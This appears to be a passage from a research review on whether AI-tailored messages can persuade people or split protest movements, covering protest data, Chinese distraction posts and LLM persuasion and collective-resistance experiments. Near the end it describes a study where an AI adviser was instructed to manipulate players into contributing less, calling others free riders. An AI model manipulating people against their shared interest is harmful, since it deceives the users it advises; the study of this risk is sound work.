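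In cities of more than 100,000 people, an increase of 0.13 in this number, roughly the change from a 90–10 split to 81–19, went with 37 percent fewer protesters and a 7.5-point lower probability of any protest. The comparison accounts for differences in the total number of users. The split had no association with how people voted. News of the fraud was available on both networks, but people in the divided cities could not all see the same plans or watch the same friends agree to come.

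The estimate for VK as a whole relies on chance variation in which cities Durov's classmates came from. Enikolopov and colleagues had no comparable source of variation for the split between networks, and they avoid saying that the split caused fewer protests. Cities where Facebook had caught on may have differed in other ways. In smaller cities, the association between the split and protests was not statistically significant.

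Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, reported that the analysis behind their main result used wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities, and so wrong distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. When they reran it with the correct distances, the number of students from Durov's years no longer predicted how many people used VK, so the method no longer worked. They attribute this to the two distances being almost perfectly correlated, which means the analysis can't separate their effects. With only one of the distances, or with driving distances instead, the results are close to the original ones. This explanation is plausible, partly because cities that sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests in the corrected data. But the estimates depend more on the choice of control variables than they seemed to in 2020.

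Private, tailored messages would divide an audience further than two networks do, since each recipient would see a different text, but people would still have a shared place to make plans. A protester in Moscow who received a discouraging message could open VK and see that thousands of people were coming. The Russian evidence therefore gives little reason to think that private messages alone would stop a protest. They would be more dangerous if they persuaded part of a movement to leave the shared channel, for example by convincing members that the police were running it, though a generic rumour could also do that.

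### Why Chinese officials changed the subject

The Chinese government's censors also seem to worry more about people organizing than about criticism. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, summarize their research from 2013 and 2014 on which posts the censors removed. Social media users could criticize the government, its officials and their policies a good deal, but the censors stopped discussions that could lead to collective action on the ground. Criticism can even be useful to the leadership in Beijing, which learns from it how local officials are behaving.

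The government also pays people to post under false names. Chinese internet users call them the "50c party" because of a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. King and colleagues found that the rumour was false. Most journalists and academics believed that these writers argued with the government's critics, as did King and colleagues at first.

Emails leaked in 2014 from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China, included copies of posts that workers had sent to prove they had completed their assignments. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the emails and used them to estimate that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year across the country.

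Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. Most praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other national symbols. By contrast, in a sample of 128 posts by users whom others had accused of posting for the government as part of the 50c party, 65 percent argued about politics or taunted foreign countries, and only 5 percent offered this kind of praise.

The Chinese government's fake posts also came in coordinated bursts. *Chinese government wields fake social media posts against collective action, study finds* (Powell, 2016) reports that the government wanted them to look like "viral" outbursts of ordinary activity. King and colleagues conclude that it was trying to distract people from discussions and events that might lead to collective action.

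Arguing with critics keeps attention on the subject of their criticism, which may help explain why China's government did not try to persuade or divide them individually, even though it knows a great deal about its citizens. If a hundred accounts defend a local official against a charge of corruption, everyone who sees the exchange learns that many people are discussing the charge. Posting about revolutionary martyrs instead avoids spreading that information. A public wedge message has a similar drawback to arguing, because it has to mention the dispute it is meant to inflame.

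Distraction is also easier to organize than personalized messaging. The writers in Zhanggong did not need to know who their readers were or what they believed, and misjudging any one of them did not matter. In the Hong Kong experiment, the same message encouraged some students to protest and discouraged others, whereas a post on an unrelated subject is unlikely to send anyone to a march. The government also did not depend on messages, because censors could delete a call to protest and the police could arrest its author.

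None of this shows that Chinese officials compared the two approaches and rejected tailoring. The emails came from a local office whose job was to post in public, so they would not reveal private messages sent by the security services. They also date from 2013 and 2014, when someone would have had to write each tailored message by hand. GoLaxy's leaked documents suggest that at least one Chinese company later wanted to use AI for this. King and colleagues studied the content and timing of the posts. Their evidence that the government wanted to distract people is strong, but they did not measure whether the posts prevented any protests.

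### Fear, distrust and data

A government that watches a movement can weaken it without sending any messages, because people who know they are being watched may be afraid to take part. Surveillance can also make members distrust each other and provide facts for tailoring messages.

Fear probably helped to shrink the 2016 march in Hong Kong. Lam Wing-kee, a bookseller whom the mainland authorities had detained, was due to lead it, and the organizers expected 100,000 people. Lam withdrew that morning because he feared for his safety, and only about 26,000 people came. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that the announcement of his withdrawal may have reduced turnout, though organizers of these marches also tended to overestimate their size.

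The Hong Kong surveys provide firmer evidence of what people were afraid to say. Cantoni and colleagues asked some students directly about sensitive opinions. They gave others a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody revealed a view on any particular statement. When asked directly, 22 percent said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, but the list responses implied that about 39 percent did. The two methods gave about the same results for support of independence and dislike of the Communist Party. Students were hiding the opinion most likely to get them into trouble and were fairly open about the rest, so their reports of having marched are probably honest too. However, they may have been hiding their support for violence from disapproving classmates as much as from the police, and the lists can't show whether anyone stayed home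 out of fear.

These students also lived in a city where marching was still legal. Beijing's national security law for Hong Kong took effect in the summer of 2020, and students might have answered the same questions very differently after that.

Surveillance can also make people angry enough to resist, though evidence from communist Poland now supports this idea less well than it supports a deterrent effect on sabotage. Hager and Krakowski, in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, originally reported that communities with secret police officers had more protests but less sabotage. In a 2021 correction, they added control variables they had left out of one stage of the analysis. The result for protests weakened and was no longer statistically significant, while the result for sabotage became stronger. Sabotage may be easier to deter because a few people have to plan it in secret, and one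 informer can expose them all.

The best evidence that surveillance damages trust comes from East Germany, where people trusted each other less in places that had had more Stasi informers. But those informers were neighbours and colleagues. A camera or a program that reads phone messages gives people no reason to suspect a friend as long as they know how the government got its information, though they often don't. When an FBI letter used details from wiretaps, the Newtons blamed an insider. A tailored message that uses details from electronic surveillance can therefore make members distrust each other, even if they don't believe what it says.

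The FBI's letters, the Stasi's files and Anthropic's Iranian case are good evidence that governments and other groups collect data to tailor messages. There is much less evidence that tailoring makes the messages better at breaking up a group.

Fear makes it particularly hard to tell whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive. Suppose a government texts each member of a banned student group, mentioning the member's tutor and the time of the last meeting, and half of them stop coming. They may have found the argument in the text convincing, or they may have realized that someone was watching them. A text that gave only the time and place of the meeting might have worked just as well. A fair test of tailoring would therefore compare the tailored message with both a generic message and one that shows only that the sender knows who the recipient is.

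## Experiments on whether tailoring makes AI messages more persuasive

Experiments can isolate the effect of tailoring, which is hard to do when a government texts real activists, because the texts also change other things, such as how frightened the activists are. Experimenters have a language model write several versions of the same argument, show each version to randomly chosen people, and compare how far opinions move. If the model, the issue and the length stay the same, any difference should come from the information about the reader that the model was given. Results have been mixed on whether tailoring helps. In the largest experiment it did, but by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

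### Generic, tailored and wrongly tailored messages

The clearest design has the model write three messages: a generic one based only on the issue, a tailored one based on facts about the reader, and a wrongly tailored one based on facts that don't fit the reader. The third message controls for the possibility that writing for a particular kind of person makes a message livelier, whoever reads it.

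*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used this design with GPT-4. Participants answered questions about themselves, and a web application sent one to nine of their answers to GPT-4, which wrote a message in real time. The table shows how many percentage points each version moved people's views, compared with a control group.

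| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic messages were significantly more persuasive than the wrongly tailored ones. The correctly tailored messages fell in between and were not clearly different from either, though on China and NATO they were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader instead of one did not make its messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have learned mainly stereotypes of demographic groups, so that a message written for young religious Democrats puts off many of them.

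In the NATO results, the tailored message beat the wrongly tailored one by almost 5 points, so without the generic message for comparison, tailoring would have seemed to work.

Some of the earlier evidence for tailoring doesn't compare tailored messages with generic ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied the personality trait of openness to experience, roughly a taste for the new and unfamiliar. They had ChatGPT rewrite political Facebook ads for people high and low on this trait, and picked the ten pairs that differed most. About 800 people in Britain then rated how persuasive the ads were, from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by about 0.03 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the ad and the reader. With the older GPT-3, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Without a generic version of these ads,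 the experiment can't show whether matching made them more persuasive or mismatching made them less so.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) compared tailored messages with untailored ones in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Across four studies with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more influential. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), the outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate. People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are only a rough guide to a message's effect on either.

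Ben Tappin and colleagues had already found in 2023 that simple targeting by demographic and political traits could be more persuasive than sending everyone the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts note that this advantage depended on the issue. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with two of their critics that their own result was not conclusive, and said they expected other experiments to find advantages to tailoring.

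Where tailoring does make messages more persuasive, telling people about it may not be enough to protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads matched to the reader's personality. The matched ads kept their advantage despite the warnings.

### Debates with GPT-4

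The most striking figure in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

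The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2 percent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. But this comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the tailoring. When GPT-4 didn't have the information either, the odds were 21.9 percent higher than against a human without it, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Humans who had the information did no better than those who didn't.

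Comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported a significant advantage for tailoring, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that this was a calculation error. Tailoring raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 percent to a rise of 127.6 percent (P = 0.07). With 150 debates in each condition, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large advantage from none.

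### What else makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which could detect small effects. In it, 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

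The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age, party and political knowledge. In the third, a second model used the same data to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn.

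On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No tailoring method added more than 1 point in any of the three studies. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

Other changes affected persuasiveness more than tailoring did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than a 200-word message it had written.

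Two of the persuasion strategies in the experiment were forms of tailoring. In one, the model tied its argument to the person's moral values, and in the other it drew out the person's views before arguing. Both were less persuasive than simply instructing the model to be persuasive.

Telling a model to supply facts also has inconsistent effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using the same instruction to provide information. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-5's effect on the share of people who took the chatbot's side from 20 percentage points to 11. The AI models were still more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees, the models raised support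 by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI also beats skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, strongly predicted its effect.

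This experiment suggests why tailoring adds so little, although it didn't test tailoring directly. An AI that makes 37 claims in one conversation has a good chance of making the one that matters to a particular person, even if it knows nothing about them. Being personal didn't seem to help the humans much either. For 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

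Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments compared tailored messages with different things and measured different outcomes. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure comes from a comparison with human opponents, while Simchon and colleagues compared tailored ads with mismatched ones. Some of the early gains were in how persuasive people found a message, whereas the large studies that found little or no effect measured how far opinions moved.

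The generic messages differed in strength too. A good generic argument leaves little for tailoring to improve, and GPT-4's generic messages did well on three of Hackenburg and Margetts's four issues.

Length may be part of the same explanation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Simchon and colleagues used short ads. Choosing the right argument matters more when there is room for only one than when there is room for thirty. If this is correct, tailoring should matter more in a text message to a striker than in a long conversation with her. But the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a plausible guess.

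In a conversation, even an AI given no profile of the user soon learns about them. Chen and colleagues used language models to look for persuasion strategies in the transcripts, without listing any in advance. Two of the ten they found were asking about the user's situation and responding directly to what the user had said. The "untailored" conversations in such experiments are therefore partly tailored, and a profile may add little to what people reveal as they talk. This can't explain why tailoring didn't help in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, where participants couldn't reply.

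The kind of data probably matters as well, because age and party are weak clues to why a particular person holds an opinion. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailoring to people's demographics, behaviour and psychology helped change what they did. A leaflet for a smoker, for example, can address how much she smokes and why she failed to quit last time. But tailoring produced only a tiny gain in the "Levers" experiment, even though the models were given people's own reasons for their opinions.

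Experiments from 2026 haven't settled whether tailoring makes AI messages more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) put 407 people in a fictional scenario where they had no prior opinions, and had an AI assistant argue against expert advice. The most persuasive assistant was the neutral one, which didn't use the person's context. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) that GPT-4 texts tailored to each reader's profile moved opinions no more than a neutral text did. None of their 835 participants saw an untailored persuasive text from GPT-4, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring helped or hurt.

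In a November experiment, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026, *Sensed but Not Told*) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it received these measurements, compared with 12 of 46 when it didn't. The difference is large, but the sample was tiny. The chatbot was also told to guess the person's state and adapt its tone, but only in the conversations where it received the measurements, and that instruction might have made it more persuasive by itself.

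The evidence supports a small average benefit from tailoring messages to the facts in a typical voter file or survey. Most of the direct tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, which are now well behind the best models, and newer models may be better at using personal information. The studies of newer models by Chen and colleagues and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues show that AI has become very persuasive, but those studies didn't vary the tailoring.

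These experiments also don't test whether personal details help a false sender seem real, which was the main use of such details in the FBI's letters. Participants in a paid study have no reason to wonder whether a message really comes from a friend.

### Opinions and actions

Splitting a coalition means changing what its members do. Strikers leave a strike by going back to work, even if they still support it, and not by losing faith in it. Most of the results so far concern opinions, and an AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor predictor of what it can get them to do.

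In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. It also made people more likely to direct money to the organization behind the petition.

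The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

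The correlations are weak evidence. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and all eight were about equally effective at getting signatures. The weak performance of facts is more informative because it goes against what the same researchers had found for opinions.

The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. An opponent of a movement wants to stop its supporters from acting, but the experiment did not test whether models could talk people out of signing. Stopping supporters may not require changing their minds. In the Kentucky election experiment, turnout seems to have fallen among people who had given almost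 no sign beforehand that they would stay home. But the size of the petition effect can't be used to estimate how well messages would discourage action, because doing nothing is easier than signing and friends may push people to take part.

These findings weaken the case both for and against tailoring. If effects on opinions don't predict effects on actions, the 0.43-point effect in the "Levers" experiment may underestimate or overestimate how much tailoring would affect a strike.

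One of the few experiments to test whether tailoring affects what people do had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans short social media posts asking for donations to six real cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. Readers could keep a 10-cent bonus or give it to the charities.

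In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts did not do significantly better than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts did worse. When Caffier and colleagues measured each donation as a share of the person's total giving, the overall effect of tailoring was no longer quite significant. In the second experiment, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for wrongly tailored ones.

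The first experiment's figures suggest that a sender with unreliable data would do better with a generic post, as Hersh and Schaffner found for most of the campaign promises they tested. The second experiment's figures suggest that tailoring would be worthwhile even if most posts reached the wrong people.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. This can't explain any improvement in GPT-4.5's posts, which they reused from the first experiment. Readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and rated its wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55.

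AI's advantage over humans extends to donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI with professional fundraisers whose firm had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An opponent wouldn't need a lasting effect to stop a single march, but would have to keep talking to a union's members to keep them divided.

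### Individuals and their allies

All of these experiments measured individuals' responses, mostly on one issue at a time. They did not measure whether allies still trusted each other, whether two organizations kept working together, or whether anybody left a group. The participants were usually strangers to one another who answered alone, and nobody they knew was deciding the same thing.

A petition also differs from a strike or a march because each signature counts separately. People can sign without knowing whether anyone else will, and one person's refusal doesn't make the next person more likely to refuse. An average gain of 0.43 points could come from a much larger effect on a few people, which would matter in a group where people join only after enough others have, if those few usually go first.

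Participants had no allies to compare messages with, and they were paid to pay attention to the AI for several minutes, often longer. A busy union member might not give an unknown sender that much attention.

Finally, the models wrote messages about policies and charities. None of the messages was meant to change what one group of workers expects from another, for instance by telling the day shift that the night shift is about to settle separately.

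## Experiments in which messages broke or held a group

Workers who hear that the night shift is about to settle each have to guess whether it will. Experimenters can create the same problem in a laboratory by making each person's earnings depend on what the others in a small group decide. In most of these experiments, one person uses money to divide the group, and the members use messages to stay together. In one from 2026, an AI adviser urged every member of a group to contribute less.

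### Taking from one player and paying the other

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Suppose a ruler wants to take property from his subjects, who belong to two groups, and only resistance by both groups can stop him. He can take from one group and share what he takes with the other.

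The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned this into a laboratory game with one leader and two other players. The table shows what each player earns, according to their 2012 paper, *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*.

| What happens | Leader | Victim | Favoured player |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader takes nothing | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The leader takes from one player, and nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
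| Only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the favoured player resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The leader takes 6 from the victim, but half of it is lost. He keeps 2 of the remaining 3 and gives 1 to the favoured player. She now earns 9 by doing nothing and can earn at most 8 by resisting. If she cares only about money, she does nothing. The victim expects this and also does nothing, because resisting alone would cost him another 1.

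The leader can also take from both players, which leaves them with 2 each and gives him 12. Each would earn 7 if both resisted, so each would resist if confident that the other would. This is a coordination problem of the kind Chwe described. If the leader instead pays one player just 1, she has no motive to resist, even if she is confident that the other player will.

Real players behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Across all versions of the experiment, they defeated 69 percent of the leaders' early attempts to take from both. Leaders soon learned to take from only one, as they did in 95.5 percent of attacks after the tenth round.

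Cason and Mui first ran the game for *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007). The students played 50 rounds, with new partners each round, and the instructions never mentioned leaders or victims. In some sessions, the two players could send each other nonbinding messages about whether they intended to resist. Leaders took nothing in 7 percent of rounds when the players could not send messages, and in 25 to 37 percent when they could, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader's decision.

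When the players sent their messages after the leader had chosen a victim, and he could not read them, the favoured player's message mattered most.

| Who said they would resist | Attacks on one player | Both resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 141 | 0 (0%) |
| Only the victim | 443 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Only the favoured player | 78 | 9 (11.5%) |
| Both | 228 | 110 (48.2%) |

The victim's promise to resist had almost no effect by itself. But when the favoured player also promised, the two defeated nearly half of the attacks, even though she would lose money by resisting. Some players apparently disliked the leader's behaviour enough to pay to stop it, but without messages a victim could not tell whether he had such a partner.

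The favoured players who promised to resist might have resisted anyway, so these rates may overstate the effect of promising. Comparing sessions with and without messages gives better evidence that messages helped. In the last 30 rounds, joint resistance to attacks on one player was 7.1 percent without messages and 14.8 percent with them, while the attack rate was 92.5 percent without messages and 75.3 percent with them. Resistance varied widely between sessions, from 0 to 23.7 percent without messages and from 1.2 to 43.1 percent with them. Still, the difference in attacks is statistically significant by a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction.

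The other player sent these messages, but the table suggests what an opponent could gain by forging them. A victim who is falsely told that his partner won't resist has little reason to resist himself, and the forger doesn't need to know anything else about him.

### When the leader knows who resisted

Most coalitions face the same opponent more than once. Repeated play should make resistance easier, because players can learn whom to trust, but it also lets the leader punish a favoured player who resists. Cason and Mui tested both effects by keeping the same three people together for several rounds. The table shows the results after the first 20 rounds.

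| Partners | Attacks, no messages | Attacks, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same for about 8 rounds, ending at random | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Same for all 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Messages reduced attacks in every version of the experiment. Players also wasted less money resisting alone, and their partner's latest message predicted their choices better than the partner's actions in earlier rounds.

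Without messages, playing repeatedly with the same people helped less than one might expect, probably in part because leaders retaliated. In nine of the eight-round games, only the favoured player resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader made that player the next victim. When both players resisted in the first round, the leader then targeted the previously favoured one in 10 of 13 games.

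Cason and Mui then ran six sessions in which they reshuffled the two players' labels every round. The leader could still see that a favoured player had resisted, but he no longer knew who it was. Favoured players resisted 30.2 percent of attacks, up from 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, though the players could not message each other.

This is one of the few experiments that directly measure how much information about individuals helps someone divide a group. The leader's offer was the same in both versions, so the difference came from his ability to choose whom to target. An employer who learns which skilled workers voted to support the cleaners' strike has the same advantage, whatever he writes in his letters to them.

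Leaders can also exploit the players' messages. In the 2007 experiment, players wrote different things when leaders could read their messages, and leaders used what they read to decide whom to attack. Communication therefore protects a group best when the leader can't read it. Cason and Mui mention China's requirement, new at the time, that microblog users prove their identity before posting, which would let the authorities see who is ready to support whom.

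Each player in these games was one person, while a coalition usually consists of organizations that must first reach their own decisions. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each player with a group. Groups attacked and resisted at the same rates as individuals, and communication again helped.

### Separate offers and false reports of them

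The leader in this game makes a separate offer to one faction. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule and the economist Kathryn Spier catalogue such tactics in *Divide and Conquer* (2010), for situations where an outsider would lose if the players cooperated. In a 2009 draft, they list sabotaging the players' communication, bribing them and penalizing them. They apply the idea to labour and antitrust law, among other fields, and discuss when dividing people benefits society. For example, customers gain when a coalition of price-fixing companies breaks up.

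Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, analyse a case in which several people want to sue the same defendant and a lawsuit has a fixed cost. Suppose two people each have a claim worth 10 and a lawsuit costs 12 in total. Together they would win 20 and have 8 left after costs, or 4 each. Neither would sue alone, since it would cost 12 to win 10. The defendant offers the first plaintiff slightly more than 4 and the second almost nothing. The first does better by accepting, whatever the second does. The second knows this and would lose money by suing alone, so accepts too. The defendant pays a little over 4 to end two claims worth 20.

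Che and Spier find that plaintiffs lose more when there are more of them and when the defendant approaches them one after another. They also find that plaintiffs can do better as a group by paying each other.

In this example, the second plaintiff gives up because of what she believes about the first. If the defendant could convince her that the first had already settled, she would give up before he had paid the first anything. A false report can therefore have the same effect as a bribe and cost him almost nothing. But she has to believe it, and she can check it with one phone call. Keeping the real offer secret would not help the defendant, because it can discourage her only if she knows about it.

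Bystanders may also stay out because they think an attack has nothing to do with them. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model an attacker who strikes one target while others try to work out why. If they conclude that he has a grievance against only that target, they don't help, and the isolated target surrenders. An attacker can isolate a target more easily when attacks take a lot of resources and when one victim's fate has little to do with the next one's. Bystanders are presumably more likely to see a attack that takes a lot of resources as a personal quarrel than as the start of a campaign.

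In this model, an attacker benefits from making his motives look narrow. A company closing one warehouse could write to workers at the others that the problem was local, giving a different local reason in each letter. Tailoring should help because each site has its own history, but workers who compared letters might notice that the company had given each site a different reason. The model doesn't show how often such reassurance works.

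Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, apply a similar idea to people whose livelihoods AI threatens. They argue that artists and writers who are already losing work get little help from people who expect to be affected later. In their model, two movements fight a series of battles, and a movement loses the conflict once its losses exceed its wins by the number of parts it has. Splitting up makes each part weaker but gives the movement more chances to recover.

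In the model, unity is clearly best only against a strong opponent. If the opponent is twice as strong as the movement and has two parts, a united movement has a 33 percent chance of winning, compared with 20 percent if it splits in two and 11 percent if it splits in three. Against an opponent half as strong, the chances are 76, 80 and 76 percent, so a movement in two parts does slightly better than a united one.

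In the model, uniting also leaves members worse off at first, and the benefits come later. Members who care mostly about the present, or who think they will lose anyway, therefore prefer to stay apart. An opponent could encourage either attitude with a generic message. Park and Tegmark offer historical examples in support, but nobody has tested the model by sending such messages to a real movement.

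### An AI adviser that urged people to give less

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested messages that could make a group fail. They recruited 1,283 people online to play a game about preventing a flood, mostly in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. If the pool reached an average of 6 tokens per player, there was no flood and everyone kept the tokens they had left. If it fell short, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone would lose their remaining tokens for that round. Players were paid for the tokens they kept.

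If everybody gives 6, each player keeps 4. If nobody gives anything, each has a one in five chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. But a player who gives less while the others make up the difference does best.

Groups in the control condition made one decision per round. In the other conditions, players made a provisional choice, either read a short message in favour of giving more or talked with an AI adviser for at least 30 seconds, and then confirmed or changed their choice. Some advisers had instructions to encourage generosity, and others to encourage selfishness. All members of a group had the same kind of adviser.

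Half the advisers of each kind also received a profile of the player. Before the game, players had answered nine questions about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. The researchers used the answers to classify them as cooperative, individualistic or competitive. The selfish adviser told individualistic players that giving less was the rational way to earn more. Its instructions for cooperative players were to describe the others as free riders and use phrases such as "others won't sacrifice like you".

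| Condition | Players | Average contribution | Rounds won out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 241 | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 207 | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Generous adviser, generic | 217 | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Generous adviser, tailored | 199 | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish adviser, generic | 206 | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish adviser, tailored | 213 | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

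The tailored selfish adviser lowered contributions by only 0.89 tokens per player, or 14 percent, but groups won 46 percent fewer rounds because they had little to spare. Five players who each give the control average of 6.30 tokens contribute 31.5, which is 1.5 more than the 30 they need. At 5.41 each, the average with the selfish adviser, they contribute about 27, which is 3 too few. Groups varied around these averages, so some control groups failed and some groups with a selfish adviser succeeded.

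One player calculated that the group could spare one token. The group had reached 31 in the previous round, when this player gave 8, so giving 7 would still leave it with 30. That was correct as long as nobody else also gave less. If all five had given one token less, the group would have had only 26.

The selfish adviser was instructed to help players earn as much as possible, but players who had the tailored version earned 28 percent less than the control group. Its advice could raise one player's earnings, but not those of a whole group that followed it.

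The generous adviser's effect faded after the first round, while the selfish adviser still had a significant effect at the end of the game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfishness may be easier to establish than cooperation. However, the selfish adviser suggested a larger change, giving two or three fewer tokens, while the generous one typically suggested giving one more. Control groups also won three quarters of their rounds, which left more room to do worse than to do better. And once a group had failed, its members had reason to expect less from each other, even without further advice.

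### How much the profile added

Most of the damage came from the generic selfish adviser, which lowered contributions by 0.68 tokens. Groups that received its advice also lost 1.21 rounds. Tailoring the advice to the profile lowered contributions by a further 0.21 tokens, and groups lost another half a round. Tailoring therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total fall in contributions, compared with a twentieth in the biggest experiment on individual opinions.

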